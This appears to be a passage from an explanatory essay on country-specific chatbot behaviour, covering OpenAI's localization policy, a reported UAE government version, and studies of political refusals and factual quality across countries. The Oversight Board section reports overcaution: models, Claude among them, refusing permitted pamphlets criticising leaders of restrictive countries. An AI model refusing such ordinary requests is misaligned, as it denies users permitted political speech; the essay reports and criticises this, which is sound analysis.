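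OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't explicitly cover a situation. The revision appears to have kept the limits on localization. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found that the section containing those limits, on what OpenAI calls red-line principles, was unchanged, and that the levels of authority were fundamentally the same.

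The revision did change the guidance on tone. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed instructions on style because it believes the form of a response should suit the user's language, culture and individual preferences. OpenAI treats users' comments and context as the evidence of what they prefer. This approach is closer to personalization than to a national default, and it fits the evidence that people in the same country disagree about style.

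Objectivity is a firmer rule. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on a guess about what they would like to hear. A user's nationality would presumably also be too weak a basis for that assumption.

Mowshowitz also found that the explanation of root rules now puts more emphasis on avoiding violations of applicable laws, which he considers a change for the worse. This matters for localization because OpenAI's policy lets a national version of ChatGPT leave out content only for legal reasons. If 80% of a country's people object to a kind of answer that no law forbids, the policy allows a different tone but not a refusal. The company can still remove an answer that 80% want if their government bans it.

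OpenAI promises to tell users when this happens. Each affected response should indicate what type of information the company has removed and why, without revealing it, and should identify anything added. OpenAI also commits, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. System messages are instructions that OpenAI can insert into a conversation without the user seeing them.

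Those promises cover consumer products. OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models, and organisations that buy subscriptions, to follow the same principles, but doesn't require them to. A shorter set of commitments applies to every deployment. It bars severe harms such as terrorism and mass surveillance, forbids using the models to manipulate people or erode participation in civic processes, and protects privacy. A government deploying its own chatbot could therefore have more freedom over content than OpenAI allows itself in ChatGPT. All of this describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company acknowledges that the models don't yet fully do so.

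### A version for the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its localization policy, the news site Semafor reported on a project that could be hard to reconcile with it. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI was preparing for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate. People familiar with the project expected the model to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and said it might have content restrictions. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

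This account comes from one anonymous source and describes what a customer wanted while the partners were still settling the details. But G42 is an important customer. Its chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, and an investment company backed by G42 had bought shares in OpenAI the previous October. OpenAI has commercial reasons to accommodate the UAE government, regardless of what most people there want from a chatbot.

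The public was to keep the global ChatGPT. OpenAI planned to adapt it only where Emirati law prohibits content, and to tell users when it did so. Albergotti gives the hypothetical example of a country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asked about gay rights might be told that the request violates the law. Blocking that question would stretch the ban, since asking about gay rights is not promoting them. A cautious company may block more than the law requires, because the penalty for blocking too little is usually more obvious.

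OpenAI makes country-specific versions by training an existing model further, which is much cheaper than building a new one. But models are unpredictable and users can sometimes get around their restrictions, so a version's behaviour won't match the country's law exactly.

It isn't clear which of OpenAI's commitments would apply to the government version. The rule against changing the balance of facts covers ChatGPT as a consumer product, so it may not cover a tool for civil servants. The ban on manipulation applies everywhere, but people could disagree about whether a chatbot manipulates officials by repeating official positions to them.

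OpenAI's later release notes also mention the UAE. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), some workspaces have "UAE inference residency", which means the model runs on computers in the UAE, wherever the user is. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra without support for these workspaces. In November, it said they would keep GPT-5.6 Terra, an older model it planned to retire elsewhere in ChatGPT's work tools. Hosting models in one country can evidently leave some customers with older models. But none of this concerns the models' answers about politics, so it doesn't establish that the government version is in use.

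### Criticising leaders from an Australian address

Chatbots can also treat countries differently when no company has announced a national version. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested this for political criticism. It was the first evaluation of language models by the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board's researchers gave ten commercial models seven prompts, including requests for critical pamphlets, limericks and reasons to join protests.

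The targets were the leaders and governments of ten countries. The Board classed Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States as permissive, and Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey as restrictive, using rankings by Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on political freedom. The researchers asked in English from an internet address in Australia.

On average, the models refused 14% of requests about permissive countries and 34% of requests about restrictive ones, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*. For example, Anthropic's Claude would make a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III, but declined to make one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader, according to Tang (2026) in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online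 speech*.

The difference depends on who is being criticised, not on who the user is, so this is not localization in the usual sense. Someone in Brisbane planning a protest outside the Chinese consulate gets the refusal. Australians probably didn't want this, since nearly all of them supported public criticism of the government in Pew's survey. The pattern also doesn't clearly reflect opinion in the restrictive countries. In Turkey, one of the five, the 33-country survey found substantial support for criticising the government.

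The models still complied with about two-thirds of the requests about restrictive countries, so they weren't simply applying national laws either. The Oversight Board concludes that their responses reinforce the laws and customs of these countries, "whether through intentional design choices or not". It couldn't determine the cause, but suggests that biases in the training data or companies' assessments of risk and liability may be responsible. *Chilling Political Dissent*, from the American think tank AEI, highlights that the Board couldn't determine the cause, but argues that free-speech advocates should take the findings seriously.

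The remedy depends on the cause. If companies deliberately avoid offending certain governments, they can change the policy. If the pattern comes from the training data, they would have to train it out. The aim may also be to protect users, since a critical pamphlet can put its author in danger in Thailand in a way that it doesn't in Britain. In that case, a model could ask where the user lives before deciding. Each group has only five countries, so any other difference between the groups could also explain some of the gap.

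The experiment used a single location, so it can't show whether a user in Bangkok gets more refusals than one in Brisbane. To find out, researchers would have to send the same requests from both cities, in English and in Thai.

The language of a question can also change a chatbot's answer. Tang describes a study published in *Nature* in May 2026, in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on how one defines democracy. The researchers argue that governments shape the text from which models learn, though they found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots.

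Varying answers by language is a poor way to localize them, even for someone who wants national versions. A Chinese speaker in Singapore could get an answer influenced by media in mainland China, while an English speaker in Beijing would get the English-language answer. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a machine-learning specialist who wasn't involved in either study, suggests that developers check their models in several languages and avoid counting thousands of copies of one official statement as independent sources.

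### How well chatbots describe 15 countries

A chatbot that refuses to write a pamphlet about a government may still give facts about it. Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, tested factual descriptions of two sensitive topics in each of 15 countries, such as elections in Egypt, secularism in France and the caste system in India. During 2025, they asked the free versions of eight chatbots for short descriptions, using neutral prompts in English and local languages.

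One group of experts wrote or checked a reference paragraph on each topic. A second group used these paragraphs for orientation and scored the chatbots' answers from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone. Answers about Britain, Spain, Brazil, Canada and Egypt averaged more than 4.10 overall, while those about Indonesia, Argentina and Mexico averaged 3.88 or slightly less. Balance scores were lowest for Peru, at 3.38, and for France and India, both at 3.50.

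Egypt is in the top group despite its restrictive government. Several chatbots gave detailed accounts of how the country treats gay people, including police raids, online entrapment and forced medical examinations. Dragomir and colleagues attribute this to decades of reporting by journalists and human-rights groups, which gave the models plenty to learn from. On Indonesia's West Papua region, where evidence is more scattered, the chatbots often resorted to phrases about "long-standing tensions".

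They were more reserved about how rulers hold power. On Saudi Arabia, they described the monarchy's formal institutions competently but were cautious about how patronage and coercion work in practice. This might be a milder form of the reluctance that the Oversight Board found. But the answers about France were similarly vague, often leaving out the 2004 law on religious symbols in schools and the 2010 ban on covering the face, and France doesn't suppress discussion of either. Vague answers are therefore weak evidence of deference to a government.

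Scores differed more between chatbots than between countries. Grok averaged 4.59 and Meta AI 3.63, while the best- and worst-served countries were roughly half a point apart. Comparing countries also requires caution because each had its own topics and experts. British experts judging a description of the National Health Service had an easier subject than Argentine experts judging one of the military dictatorship, and stricter experts in one country would lower its score. The ratings measure experts' views of quality, so they don't show what most Egyptians or Argentines would want to read.

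Public preferences explain little of the country-specific behaviour in these studies. The UAE project follows a government's wishes, and OpenAI's rules for removing content follow the law. The Board found an association with restrictive laws but did not establish a cause. The quality of factual answers seems to depend largely on what people have documented.

### When a majority wants less information

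A localized chatbot might stop providing, for example, the detailed answers about gay people in Egypt. In a country where most people want a chatbot to refuse questions about homosexuality, and the law backs them, a gay teenager may have no other safe way to ask.

Supporters of localization can reply that a global default isn't neutral. Most countries can't build a leading model, so their people use models from foreign companies, usually with the secular leaning that Meta's researchers found. If a devout country's voters and legislators have chosen stricter rules for books and television, it's fair to ask why a company in California should set a different rule for chatbots.

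They also argue that a government may block a service if the company ignores its laws. The teenager would then lose help with homework and health as well, and might have to rely on a domestic chatbot that censors more and is less open about it. A localized version would keep most of the service available.

Localization can protect speech in other countries. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Oversight Board member Suzor argues that the models tested reflect the speech restrictions of repressive countries and so limit every user's freedom of expression. If a company must obey a restrictive law, applying it only in that country does less damage than letting it also affect users elsewhere, such as in Brisbane.

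However, the satisfaction test counts everyone's opinion of an answer that few of them will ever request. If 700 of a country's 1,000 users want the chatbot to refuse questions about gay relationships, refusing satisfies 70% of users. But if only 50 users ask such a question and 45 of them want an answer, refusing fails 90% of the people who asked, to please hundreds who would never have seen the answer.

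The test also doesn't account for how much people care. If 70% of people want the AI to refuse and 30% want it to answer, answering does more good overall when a refusal harms the average person in the minority more than 2⅓ times as much as an answer harms the average person in the majority. That seems likely when the question is how to avoid entrapment or get treatment for HIV. It's less obvious for a request to ridicule a religion, because believers may care intensely and the user can easily do without the joke.

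A supporter of localization could object that people in a society have a legitimate interest in what others read, as parents do when they want their children protected from certain material. That concern is a stronger reason for a separate default for children than for withholding information from adults. The Global Dialogues suggest such a default could be popular.

Appealing to the majority is even less convincing when the government hasn't asked people what they want. Where the law forbids criticism of a ruler, people can't openly campaign to change it and may not answer surveys candidly. A company that says it respects local values may therefore be following only the wishes of the people in power.

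Notices are the most modest safeguard. A user who learns that a legal restriction has removed something can look elsewhere, and won't mistake an incomplete answer for a complete one. Notices also let journalists track what a government has banned. But they don't supply the missing information. In a country where the police entrap gay people online, a message saying that a question about gay rights breaks the law might also frighten the user, who could reasonably worry about who else can see the conversation. And a company can attach a notice only to changes it knows about. The refusals in the Oversight Board's study may be unintended, in which case they would come without a notice.

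Limits based on rights go further, because they would stop a company from obeying some laws. The Oversight Board points out that international human rights law protects political criticism and restricts governments' power to suppress it. On that view, a law against insulting a king doesn't justify refusing to help with a pamphlet that criticises him, however many people support the law. The Board wants companies to analyse the effects on human rights when they train and evaluate models.

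The objection is that somebody has to decide which laws violate rights, and a private company has no obvious authority to overrule a national parliament. OpenAI raises a similar worry about users' instructions, arguing that if it trained models to decide which ones to obey based on its own idea of what is good for society, it would become a judge of morality on a very broad scale. Relying on treaties would give a company less discretion than relying on its own opinion, but governments disagree about how those treaties apply to religion and sexuality. A company that refused to comply with such a law might also have to leave the country.

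Companies could reduce many conflicts by having separate rules for what a chatbot brings up and what it will answer when asked. In a conservative country, it could use restrained language and avoid raising sexual subjects unprompted, but still answer an adult's direct question. That would satisfy people who mainly dislike coming across such material, and it would keep the information available to those who need it. People who want the chatbot to refuse everyone would still object, and answering would be illegal where the law bans the information itself.

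If a country banned health information for gay men, OpenAI could not obey the law there and also keep one of its promises. It promises that people will have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, which could plausibly include how to get treatment for HIV, and it states no exception for national law. But it also lets legal compliance override the usual limits on localization.
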